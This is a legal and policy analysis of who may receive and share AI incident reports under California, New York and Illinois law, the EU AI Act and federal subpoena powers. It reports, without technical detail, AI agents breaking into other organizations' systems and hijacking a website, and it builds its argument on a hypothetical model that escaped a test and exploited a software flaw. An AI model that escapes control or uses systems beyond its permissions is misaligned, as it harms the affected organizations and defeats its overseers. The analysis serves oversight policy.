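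Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face incident, KQED reported. At least in this case, the fear that security agencies will get their information through a civilian regulator looks misplaced, because the company told the authorities directly and California's regulator had no legal right to a report.

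Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation. Documents that his office obtains from OpenAI would probably not count as incident reports or employee reports. In that case, SB 53 would not require him to consider any risks before sharing them.

### The November proposals

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the summer's incidents brought pressure to strengthen the law, including from OpenAI, which had once opposed it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

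The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards for AI companies, and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

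These powers would require the state to know much more. Officials could not order an effective shutdown without knowing where a model runs and how to stop it. To enforce a cap on self-improvement, they would need to know how far each company has automated its own research. The independent testers would also hold sensitive records, but SB 53's need-to-know rule binds only OES.

None of the main recommendations in the governor's announcement limits who may receive the reports or how recipients may use them. *Trust but Verify* also urges California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and one of its writers now works at OES. Fuller reports would help the state prevent the next accident. But if legislators expand the reports without changing the transmission clause, OES will be able to send Norwick's logs to every agency that can now receive only a short statement.

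## The New York and Illinois laws

New York and Illinois both follow SB 53 closely, often word for word, so developers' incident reports will contain much the same information in all three states. The laws differ mainly in who holds the reports and how freely the holder may share them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act gives them to the state's emergency-management and homeland-security agency. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported.

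| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports first | Office of Emergency Services | New office at DFS | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who else may receive them | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, "appropriate" state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | The same list as California |
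| Who else may receive internal-use summaries | Not stated | "Other governmental entities" | Not stated |
| Security and trade-secret risks | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| State gets a copy if the developer reports under a federal standard | Not required | Required | Not required |

The shorter deadline makes a report more useful to an intelligence agency. Three days after Norwick's model escaped, the maker of the file-transfer software would probably not have repaired the flaw, and Norwick's engineers would still be guessing at what had gone wrong. Both states let a developer correct its first report, but neither requires officials to tell earlier recipients about the correction.

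### New York's wider clause

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules". This fairly describes what companies must report, but New York's transmission clause is considerably looser than California's.

Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), lets the DFS office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities "at their discretion". It suggests factors for officials to consider, such as the severity of the incident, whether the risk continues and the need to coordinate with other agencies. Most of these are reasons to share a report. A separate paragraph lists reasons to withhold one, such as trade secrets and national security, which the office "may consider". The only thing the office must consider is whether to send the file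 to the state's Attorney General.

If the NSA asked for Norwick's report, a California official who sent it without considering the unrepaired flaw would break the law, while a New York official who did the same would not. The practical difference may be small, because the California official could consider the flaw briefly and still send the report. But a duty to consider the risk gives a hesitant official a reason to delay, and if Norwick's lawyers ever learn of the transfer, they could argue that the official neglected that duty.

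New York's transmission clause also names the internal-use summaries, which settles a question that California left open. This is modest evidence that California's silence forbids sharing them, because New York's legislators were working from a similar text and evidently thought the summaries worth adding. However, one state's drafting cannot establish what another state's legislators meant. The addition also weakens New York's limit on access. California requires a specific need to know, whereas New York's office must take "reasonable precautions" to restrict reports about internal use to staff "authorized to know the information", a test that an official can meet by authorizing someone.

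Section 1422 does not limit "governmental entities" to American ones, so the office could argue that it may send a file to a foreign regulator or intelligence service. Sharing with other states is likely to come sooner. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. This could help states that have no reporting law, and it would be better than email. But each state would hold its copy under its own law. If Texas received Norwick's report, New York's rules would not stop the Texas police from reading it.

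The public-records exemption does still apply after a report leaves the office, but only to copies held by agencies that New York's law covers. If DFS sends an incident report to the state police, a journalist cannot use New York's Freedom of Information Law to get it from them. Like California's exemption, it does not protect a copy held by the FBI.

The exemption may not cover the internal-use summaries. Section 1422 requires developers to file them, but its public-records exemption refers to assessments filed under section 1421. The rule for transmitted files refers to "any report", although the sentence before it distinguishes reports from summaries. A journalist could therefore argue that neither exemption applies. A court would probably treat the mismatch as a drafting error, since the law directs developers to submit the summaries confidentially. The state's general exemption for trade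 secrets might also protect parts of them.

New York's rule on federal standards is better for state oversight than California's. A developer that reports under a federal standard must send New York a copy of each required incident report when it sends the original to the federal authority. State officials would therefore know what the developer had reported, and could question the developer if the account looked incomplete.

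The copy could also contain far more than New York requires. An ordinary state report need only include a "short and plain statement" of the incident, but the office may designate a stricter federal standard. If that standard required Norwick to file its logs, DFS would also receive the logs and could send them to any governmental entity it chose.

### The version New York passed in 2025

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), gave incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments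 on 27 March 2026.

The 2025 version would have given the state much more detailed information. It required a developer to write a safety and security protocol describing its defenses against model theft and its detailed procedure for testing whether the model could be misused or escape control. The developer could publish the protocol with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy. But if the Attorney General or the homeland-security division asked to see it, the developer could redact only what federal law required.

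The reporting duty was also broader. A model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of a technical control, could count as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Under this test, OpenAI would have found it harder than under SB 53 to argue that it did not have to report the Hugging Face breach.

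But the 2025 version had neither a transmission clause nor a public-records exemption for any of these files. It did not specify when the homeland-security division could pass a protocol to the FBI, or prohibit it from doing so. The division could also have used the protocol for its own security work, since the bill did not limit the purposes for which it could be used.

The amendments removed the division from the list of automatic recipients and replaced its reports with files for the DFS office. Those files contain less detail than an unredacted protocol, and the public-records exemption gives them some protection from disclosure to newspapers and competitors. Security agencies lost direct access, but the amendments let DFS send its files to any of them, including the division.

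### New York's preparations

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

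The office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It could use them to limit its own discretion, for example by requiring a written request before it shares a report and a record of what it sends. As of early December, it did not appear to have proposed any rule on sharing. A regulation would also be easier to remove than a statute. The Census Bureau, for example, deleted its rule against detriment in January.

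On 3 December, DFS asked the public for information on a different subject, AI agents that carry out tasks for customers of banks and other financial companies (Faridi, 2026, *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*). The request shows that DFS has its own uses for information about AI developers. A bank examiner would want to know if the model behind a bank's customer service had recently escaped from a test, and section 1422 does not limit DFS's use of incident reports to AI safety.

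On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also support investigations elsewhere in her office. DFS must consider sending its files to her, so Norwick should expect the lawyers who could sue it to read its first account of the hospital incident. Her office has also publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, Spangler reported. Section 1422 doesn't cover those reports or what the Attorney General does with them.

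A proposed second version of the law would have New York collect more data. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit companies' computing power. Section 1422's transmission clause covers only incident reports and internal-use summaries, so legislators would have to decide who could see an audit, a question Illinois has already faced.

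### Illinois's auditors and what reaches the state

Illinois copied California's transmission clause for incident reports almost exactly, so its clause has the same weaknesses. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the emergency agency or the Attorney General may send a report to the federal government, and both must "strongly consider" the usual risks first. Illinois also doubles the number of offices that can approve sending a report, since developers must submit each one to both. If the emergency agency refused the NSA's request, the NSA could ask the Attorney General.

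The internal-use summaries have better protection. Illinois leaves them out of its transmission clause, as California does, and requires both offices to restrict access to "personnel with a specific need to know". That rule names the two offices, which makes it easier to argue that "personnel" means their own staff and not an FBI analyst. New York had included the summaries in its own clause three months before Illinois enacted its law, so Illinois legislators may have left them out on purpose, though they may also just have copied California.

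The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its own safety framework and the law's other transparency rules, and must have access to all the material reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted documents. Much less reaches the state:

1. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may forbid taking notes or removing documents.
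2. The auditor writes a report that includes a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version, and sends the redacted version to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.
4. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.

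The redactions are a stronger barrier than anything in the transmission clause, because neither state office can hand over details it has never seen. Similarly, an auditor who was not allowed to take notes has little to give an investigator. These limits also mean that state officials may not learn exactly which control failed, even when they have good reason to ask.

State officials could still obtain unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers, for example if the Attorney General demanded them in an investigation. The law exempts these records from public-records requests once either office has them. But the transmission clause does not mention them, so officials would have no duty under it to consider the risks of sending them to a federal agency. Norwick could argue that the need-to-know rule applies to any parts about its internal models, but the rest of the audit would have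 no such protection.

The developer's own copy is also exposed. The law requires the company to keep a detailed assessment of its controls for years, but unlike the 1962 amendment on census reports, it does not make the company's copy immune from legal process. A federal prosecutor could therefore subpoena the company directly, without going through Illinois. The retention rule helps the state check later whether the company hid something, but it also rules out the simplest protection, which is to delete the file.

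The public-records exemption may not cover employees' warnings because it appears to cite the wrong section. Staff may report a catastrophic risk to the emergency agency, the Attorney General or a federal authority, and Section 20 protects them from retaliation. But the exemption refers to employee reports "made under Section 30", which concerns companies' duties under other laws. Read literally, it protects no employee reports. A court would probably correct the reference, but an engineer deciding whether to report a colleague might not want to rely on that.

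From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, including former owners from the past five years. An intelligence agency trying to identify foreign investors would find this list useful. The AI law's public-records exemptions and transmission clause do not cover the statement.

Illinois could receive even less information than California if a developer opted for a federal standard. In California that option replaces only incident reports, but in Illinois it can satisfy the whole act, including the summaries and audits. The federal standard must require equivalent reporting and independent audits, but it does not have to require that the results be kept confidential or sent to Illinois. The emergency agency can designate a standard on its website, whereas New York and California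 require a regulation. By early December the agency did not appear to have designated one or issued any other guidance on the act.

In both states, outsiders would struggle to learn who had received a developer's files. Neither New York's section 1422 nor the Illinois act requires officials to notify the developer when they share its report or to record who received it. Both require annual reports with anonymized information about incidents, starting in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois, but those reports do not have to include the number of files sent to other agencies. The IRS has to count such disclosures of tax returns.

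### A financial regulator or a homeland-security agency

The case for giving the files to DFS is that foreign intelligence and police work are not its main business, so a request from the NSA would be unusual and might attract a lawyer's attention before anyone answered it. The department is also used to handling confidential business information. It has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out, and knows how much a company can lose when details of its defenses leak.

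But DFS punishes companies, so companies may write their reports to it cautiously. Financial regulators also work with prosecutors on fraud and money laundering, so a prosecutor's request for the Norwick file could seem more ordinary than the NSA's. And a new office led by compliance lawyers may find it hard to dispute an intelligence agency's claim that a software flaw is urgent.

A homeland-security agency can warn hospitals about a dangerous flaw directly, while DFS would probably have to give the information to another agency first, creating another copy that someone could misuse. The homeland-security agency's staff are also more likely to have experience with security claims and to know which questions to ask. Reporting to an emergency agency might encourage candor, but Illinois loses most of that benefit because the same report goes to the Attorney General, who alone can seek civil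 penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The argument against such an agency is that it routinely works with federal security officials and may see sharing Norwick's report with them as part of its job. Limiting the purposes for which the agency can use the report would do little to stop this, because the agency exists to prevent attacks. The Commerce Department approved wartime requests for census data almost automatically once they had become routine.

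DFS is probably the safer holder for this reason, although how much safer depends on what its officials can cite when they refuse a request. The IRS, which also had no security mission, refused ICE three times because the requests did not meet conditions in the tax code. Section 1422 has no such conditions. A DFS official who wanted to refuse the NSA would have to defend the refusal as her own judgment, while her counterpart in Illinois could at least cite a legal duty to consider what might happen if the flaw leaked.

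## The European Union's AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires regulators to keep companies' information confidential. A European official who wants to refuse a security agency's request for that information can cite this duty, while New York's statute contains no condition that an official there could cite. Article 78 does not limit regulators to using the information to make AI safer, and it leaves national criminal law in place. How well it protects the information depends largely on whether EU or national regulators hold it.

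### What regulators can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires most providers of these models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk". All providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

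These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

If documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request source code, model weights and any access that the company's own employees have, far more than the short statement American states receive. The Commission may also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. This is reasonable because a company that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them. But the company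 loses its record of what officials looked at, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep one.

Another rule could cause difficulty for Norwick in a Commission investigation. A document sent in these proceedings counts as never received if it contains malware, and Norwick's logs might contain the code its model used to break into the file-transfer software. The Commission would have to tell Norwick and let it fix the problem.

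The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

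### Incidents during testing

Norwick's model escaped during a test, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such an escape. The Act does not apply to testing a model before the provider puts it on the market. For this reason, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Anselm Küsters, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies did have to report that breach but may not have to report future ones. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic raise the same question, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

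The companies' reporting has been uneven. Officials said in July that both had told the Commission about that month's incidents before the public heard of them, Euronext reported. OpenAI also filed a report on the German website that its agents had taken over in the spring, but a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The code sets deadlines for incident reports, but not for this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

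*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

The dispute over testing also affects confidentiality. The article that requires incident reports also requires authorities to treat whatever they obtain under it in line with Article 78. If Norwick had no duty to report and briefed the AI Office voluntarily, that guarantee might not apply, but Article 78 probably covers the briefing anyway because it protects whatever authorities learn "in carrying out their tasks and activities".

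### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended dozens of the Act's provisions. It did not change *Article 78: Confidentiality*, so the article's 2024 wording is still the law.

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities (the bodies that police products on sale), the private bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". They must respect confidentiality so as to protect five interests in particular:

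- intellectual property, trade secrets and source code
- the effective enforcement of the Act, including inspections and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Three of these are the state's own secrets or proceedings. As in California, national security is most naturally a reason to keep information confidential. The Act's preamble, in DATUREX's *Recital 167* (2024), supports this reading by listing security among the interests that confidentiality should protect. But an intelligence service could argue that a regulator protects national security best by telling it about the software flaw, and paragraph 1 does not rule that out.

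Paragraph 2 lets authorities request only strictly necessary data, and requires them to secure it and to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. None of the American state AI laws has a deletion rule. But the European rule applies "in accordance with applicable Union or national law", so a national archives law might require the regulator to keep the data.

Paragraph 3 covers AI systems for biometrics, policing, migration, asylum and border control. If disclosing information that regulators exchanged in confidence about such a system would endanger security, they must first consult the authority that supplied it and the agency using the system. The exchange may not include sensitive operational data. Police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own systems keep the technical documentation on their premises, and only regulators' staff with security clearance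 may see it. These rules protect police secrets from disclosure by regulators but do not restrict police access to companies' secrets.

Paragraph 4 contains the main exceptions. Confidentiality does not affect the rights and duties of the Commission, member states and "their relevant authorities" to exchange information and issue warnings. It also does not affect anyone's obligation to provide information under national criminal law.

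Suppose the hospital was in Lyon and a French regulator held Norwick's report. French law requires officials to tell the public prosecutor about crimes they discover in their work. If switching off the alarm was a crime, the official reading the report would have to pass on its information about the engineer, even if the prosecutor had not asked for it.

The first half of paragraph 4 is harder to interpret. It preserves existing rights to exchange information but does not appear to create new ones, so an intelligence service would still need such a right under another law.

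Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. New York's clause sets no such condition for sending files abroad. The Act requires a clearer promise of secrecy from a foreign regulator than from a police force in the EU regulator's own country.

Article 78 sets no penalty for an official who breaks it. It also does not govern journalists' requests, which the Commission handles under a separate law on public access to documents. That law may lead to more disclosure than companies expect. The European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release a social media platform's risk assessment. The Commission had relied on a general presumption that release would harm commercial interests. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission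 to publish anything, but the same argument could arise over risk assessments of AI models.

### A request from an intelligence service

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It also provides that the Act shall not "in any event" affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body exercises them.

An intelligence service that wanted the Norwick file could argue that the national security exclusion means Article 78 does not apply at all, because gathering intelligence is a national security task and an EU confidentiality rule cannot obstruct it. The regulator could answer that the exclusion covers the service's work but not the regulator's. The regulator obtained the file under the Act, and it would still be handling information it holds under the Act if it sent the file to someone else.

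The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar distinction in 2020. Britain had argued that EU privacy law did not apply when telephone companies passed customers' data to its intelligence agencies, because the purpose was national security. The Court disagreed because the companies themselves had to transfer the data, and EU law governed how they handled it. The precedent is of limited help to the regulator because it concerned private companies. A regulator is part of the state, and the AI Act's exclusion applies whichever body a government entrusts with national security work.

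Article 78 is probably best read as forbidding a regulator to hand over the file voluntarily, but not as overriding a national statute that compels it to. That would still give some protection, because a government would need to have or pass such a statute and could not obtain the file through an informal request.

### Brussels and the national capitals

The AI Office is better placed than any national regulator to keep its files confidential. The EU has no intelligence service with the power to demand them. The EU's treaties require its officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave, and make its archives "inviolable", so national police cannot search them. A national intelligence service would have to persuade the Commission to share Norwick's report.

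A party seeking a file might find it easier to look for a copy held by another authority. Incident reports on general-purpose models can also go to national authorities. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office must promptly send the authority in the provider's home state serious-incident information about high-risk systems that the Office supervises. It must also share what its outside experts learn when they help monitor those systems.

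Article 78 requires the national authority to keep these copies confidential, but "in accordance with Union or national law". National law also determines the authority's other duties. Italy, for example, gave market surveillance to its National Cybersecurity Agency in 2025. A cybersecurity agency could have many legitimate reasons of its own to study a software flaw.

It is uncertain whether the protection of the EU's archives would extend to a copy held by a national AI regulator. In 2016 Slovenian police seized documents at the country's central bank, some of which belonged to the European Central Bank. The Court of Justice ruled that Slovenia had violated the EU's archives even though the papers were in Ljubljana. But national central banks are part of the European System of Central Banks, and a national AI regulator has no comparable place in the Commission. A court might well treat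 the regulator's copy of the Norwick report as an ordinary national record.

Copies may also spread within EU institutions. During talks in 2026 about access to OpenAI's models, Regnier named the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's cybersecurity directorate as possible recipients alongside the AI Office, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The agency and the directorate are civilian bodies with good reasons to learn of a dangerous flaw early.

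### Professional secrecy or purpose limitation

Article 78 mainly requires officials to keep what they learn confidential. It mentions the purpose for which data was collected only in its deletion rule, under which officials must delete the data once that purpose is fulfilled. A company could reasonably argue from this rule that the data was never meant for other uses, but that would not settle what officials may do with the data before they delete it.

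The 2026 amendments weaken the inference. They gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, chiefly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and provided that information collected under the new article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". If Article 78 already meant this, the new sentence would be unnecessary. But the drafters may have copied a standard clause, since EU competition law has had a similar one for decades.

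| | Article 78 | The 2026 clause | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files covered | Everything authorities obtain in applying the AI Act | What the AI Office collects using its new powers over AI systems | What the Commission collects in antitrust investigations |
| Rule on use | Delete when no longer needed for the original purpose | Use only for the purpose of the Act | Use only for the purpose for which the information was acquired |
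| Covers incident reports on general-purpose models | Yes | No | No |

The result is odd for a company like Norwick. If the AI Office investigated a chatbot that Norwick had built on its own model, Norwick's answers would be subject to an express limit on use. Its report on the model's escape would not, although the same office might hold both and the report would be far more useful to an intelligence service. Spying would be difficult to present as a purpose of the Act, since national security is outside its scope.

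The amendments' preamble goes further for companies that also fall under the EU's law on online platforms. It says regulators may use information from one regime to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Under the Commission's rules on fines, lawyers and experts who see the Commission's file for the company may use it only for that case and related proceedings, but the rules place no such limit on the Commission.

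Information about the engineer is better protected than information about the software flaw in one respect. EU data-protection law continues to apply alongside the Act, and it has its own purpose limitation for information about people. A regulator that wanted to reuse the engineer's name for something unrelated to AI safety would need a legal basis. However, data-protection law lets governments restrict this protection for national security and criminal investigations. In California, by contrast, officials must consider trade secrets before sending a report but not the privacy of the people in it.

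Competition law shows how much a limit on use can achieve. Under the EU's 2003 competition regulation, the Commission may use the information it collects only for the purpose for which it acquired it, apart from listed exchanges with national competition authorities and courts. The Court of Justice considered an earlier version of this rule in 1992, after Spain's competition authority used information that banks had given the Commission. The Court held that national authorities could not use the banks' answers as evidence in cases under national law. But it added that they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat the information as a reason to open an investigation, then gather the evidence again using their own powers.

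If that rule applied to Norwick, a prosecutor couldn't use its report in her case, but she could read it and then demand the logs. The Australian law on cyberattack reports leaves much the same gap. Such a rule would hinder an intelligence service even less, because the service could use the report to find the same flaw in its own copy of the file-transfer software.

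## Federal routes around a state confidentiality law

The Court of Justice could restrain Spain's competition authority because EU law ranks above national law. In the United States, a similar ranking weakens a state AI regulator's confidentiality protections. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a state confidentiality clause cannot block a valid federal order. A state can still forbid its officials to hand over files voluntarily. This gives some protection against the NSA, which may want a report on a software flaw more than any other agency but has no general power to subpoena records.

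### What a state may refuse

In 2018 the federal government sued California over a law that restricted what state and local police could tell immigration officers, such as a prisoner's release date. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld those restrictions in *United States v. California* (2019). The court accepted that they made deportations harder, but held that California could refuse to help because the federal government may not conscript state officials. On that reasoning, a state could forbid its AI regulator to answer a letter from the NSA. California, New York and Illinois have instead let their officials send incident reports to federal agencies.

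Courts have not settled whether Congress could order a state to hand over such files. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a duty on local sheriffs to check gun buyers' backgrounds, but left open whether Congress may require states merely to supply information. The 1996 immigration law on sharing people's immigration status raises a similar question. In 1999, the Justice Department thought this law could override state secrecy rules. In 2021, the Third Circuit held that the law did not override New Jersey's limits on sharing, because the law regulated governments and not private people.

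### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges. In practice, prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name without asking a judge first. Whoever receives one can ask a judge to cancel it, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a claim of irrelevance fails unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material will help the investigation.

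A state confidentiality law does not by itself keep evidence out of a federal criminal case, because federal courts decide for themselves which privileges apply. In *United States v. Gillock* (1980), a Tennessee state senator accused of taking bribes tried to keep evidence of his legislative acts out of his trial. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence, reasoning that respect for the states must yield to important federal interests such as criminal enforcement. Two years earlier, the Seventh Circuit had rejected the Illinois attorney general's argument that state sovereignty protected his office's records from a grand jury.

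The best precedent for an AI regulator comes from state tax secrecy. In *In re Hampers* (1981), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, considered a federal grand jury's demand for Massachusetts tax records. It recognized a qualified privilege, which prosecutors can overcome by showing enough need. They had to show roughly what section 6103 requires for federal returns, including that they could not reasonably get the information elsewhere. In 1979, however, a federal judge in New York had refused to cancel a subpoena for that state's income-tax records.

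*Hampers* would probably help California less than it helped Massachusetts. A court that weighs a state's interest in secrecy will look at how strictly the state itself keeps the information secret. SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to "the federal government", so California would struggle to argue that it must keep those reports from a federal grand jury. It would have a better argument for withholding the internal-use summaries, which the transmission clause does not cover. New York could not make that argument, because its clause covers both the reports and the summaries. *Hampers* is also a First Circuit ruling, so it does not bind courts in any of the three states.

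A prosecutor needs a real criminal investigation to use a grand jury, and could not properly issue a subpoena just to get information for the NSA. But once she has the file, she may be able to share it. Since the Patriot Act, the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure have let prosecutors give grand jury material involving foreign intelligence to intelligence, defense and immigration officials to help them do their jobs. The rules define foreign intelligence to include information about protecting the country from foreign spying, which might cover a flaw that foreign hackers could exploit. The prosecutor must later notify the court which agencies received the material, but the notice is filed under seal, so the developer would not see it.

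The federal rules do not require the recipient of a grand jury subpoena to keep it secret. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) could therefore warn a developer that a grand jury had subpoenaed its report, unless a court ordered otherwise. SB 53 does not require OES to give that warning.

### Administrative subpoenas

Some federal agencies can issue subpoenas without a grand jury. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The court usually checks only whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is definite enough and the information is reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court set that test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), where it said a demand could be valid even if it came from "official curiosity".

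The closest modern cases concern prescription records. States keep databases of who receives opioids and other controlled drugs. Oregon allowed police to see its records only with a court order based on probable cause, but the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sent the state administrative subpoenas. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that federal drug law overrode Oregon's court-order requirement, because Congress had let the DEA issue subpoenas without one. New Hampshire had a similar rule, and in 2022 the First Circuit enforced a DEA subpoena against the official who ran its database.

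Oregon's clause required a judge's approval, which made it much stronger than anything in the state AI laws, and it still failed. But the ruling depended on a federal statute that gave a particular agency power over a particular subject. The DEA could not use its drug powers to demand an AI incident report. Immigration and Customs Enforcement can subpoena records relevant to immigration, which might cover an engineer's visa but not a flaw in file-transfer software. The FBI can issue administrative subpoenas on a few subjects, such as child exploitation, but not for investigations in general. No reported case appears to test a state AI law against any of these powers.

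### Foreign-intelligence orders

Until 15 March 2020, the FBI could have tried using section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered "any tangible things". That version then lapsed, and the law reverted to a narrower one from 1998. The FBI can still apply to the surveillance court for business records, but only from four kinds of business: common carriers such as airlines, places of accommodation such as hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle-rental firms. Neither a state emergency office nor an AI developer is one of these businesses. The FBI must also give specific facts suggesting that the records concern a foreign power or its agent. The broader power still applies only to investigations that began, or offenses that occurred, before the lapse.

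The FBI can issue national security letters without a judge's approval, but only for certain records held by communications companies, banks and credit agencies. It might argue that a chatbot company is a communications provider and demand the names of its customers, but it could not use a letter to get an incident report, which does not fit any of the categories.

It is unsettled whether a state confidentiality law would still protect records if Congress restored a broad power to demand them. The surveillance court has published no ruling on such a law. In 2008 Judge Reggie Walton of that court decided that section 215 reached telephone records even though another federal law restricted their disclosure. If section 215's general wording could override a federal law, similar wording would probably override a state one. The presumption that protected census records in the Justice Department's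 2010 opinion would not help the state, because it concerns whether Congress meant to repeal its own laws.

### The developer's own copy

An investigator who finds the state's file hard to get, or too short to be useful, can subpoena the company. The state AI laws restrict only what officials do with the files they receive. Even if California followed the 1962 amendment on census reports and made a company's own copy immune from legal process, the immunity would bind California's courts but not a federal grand jury.

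Companies also have fewer defenses than people. A corporation has no right against self-incrimination, so it must hand over its logs even if they prove it committed a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps the company's records cannot withhold them on the ground that they would incriminate him personally.

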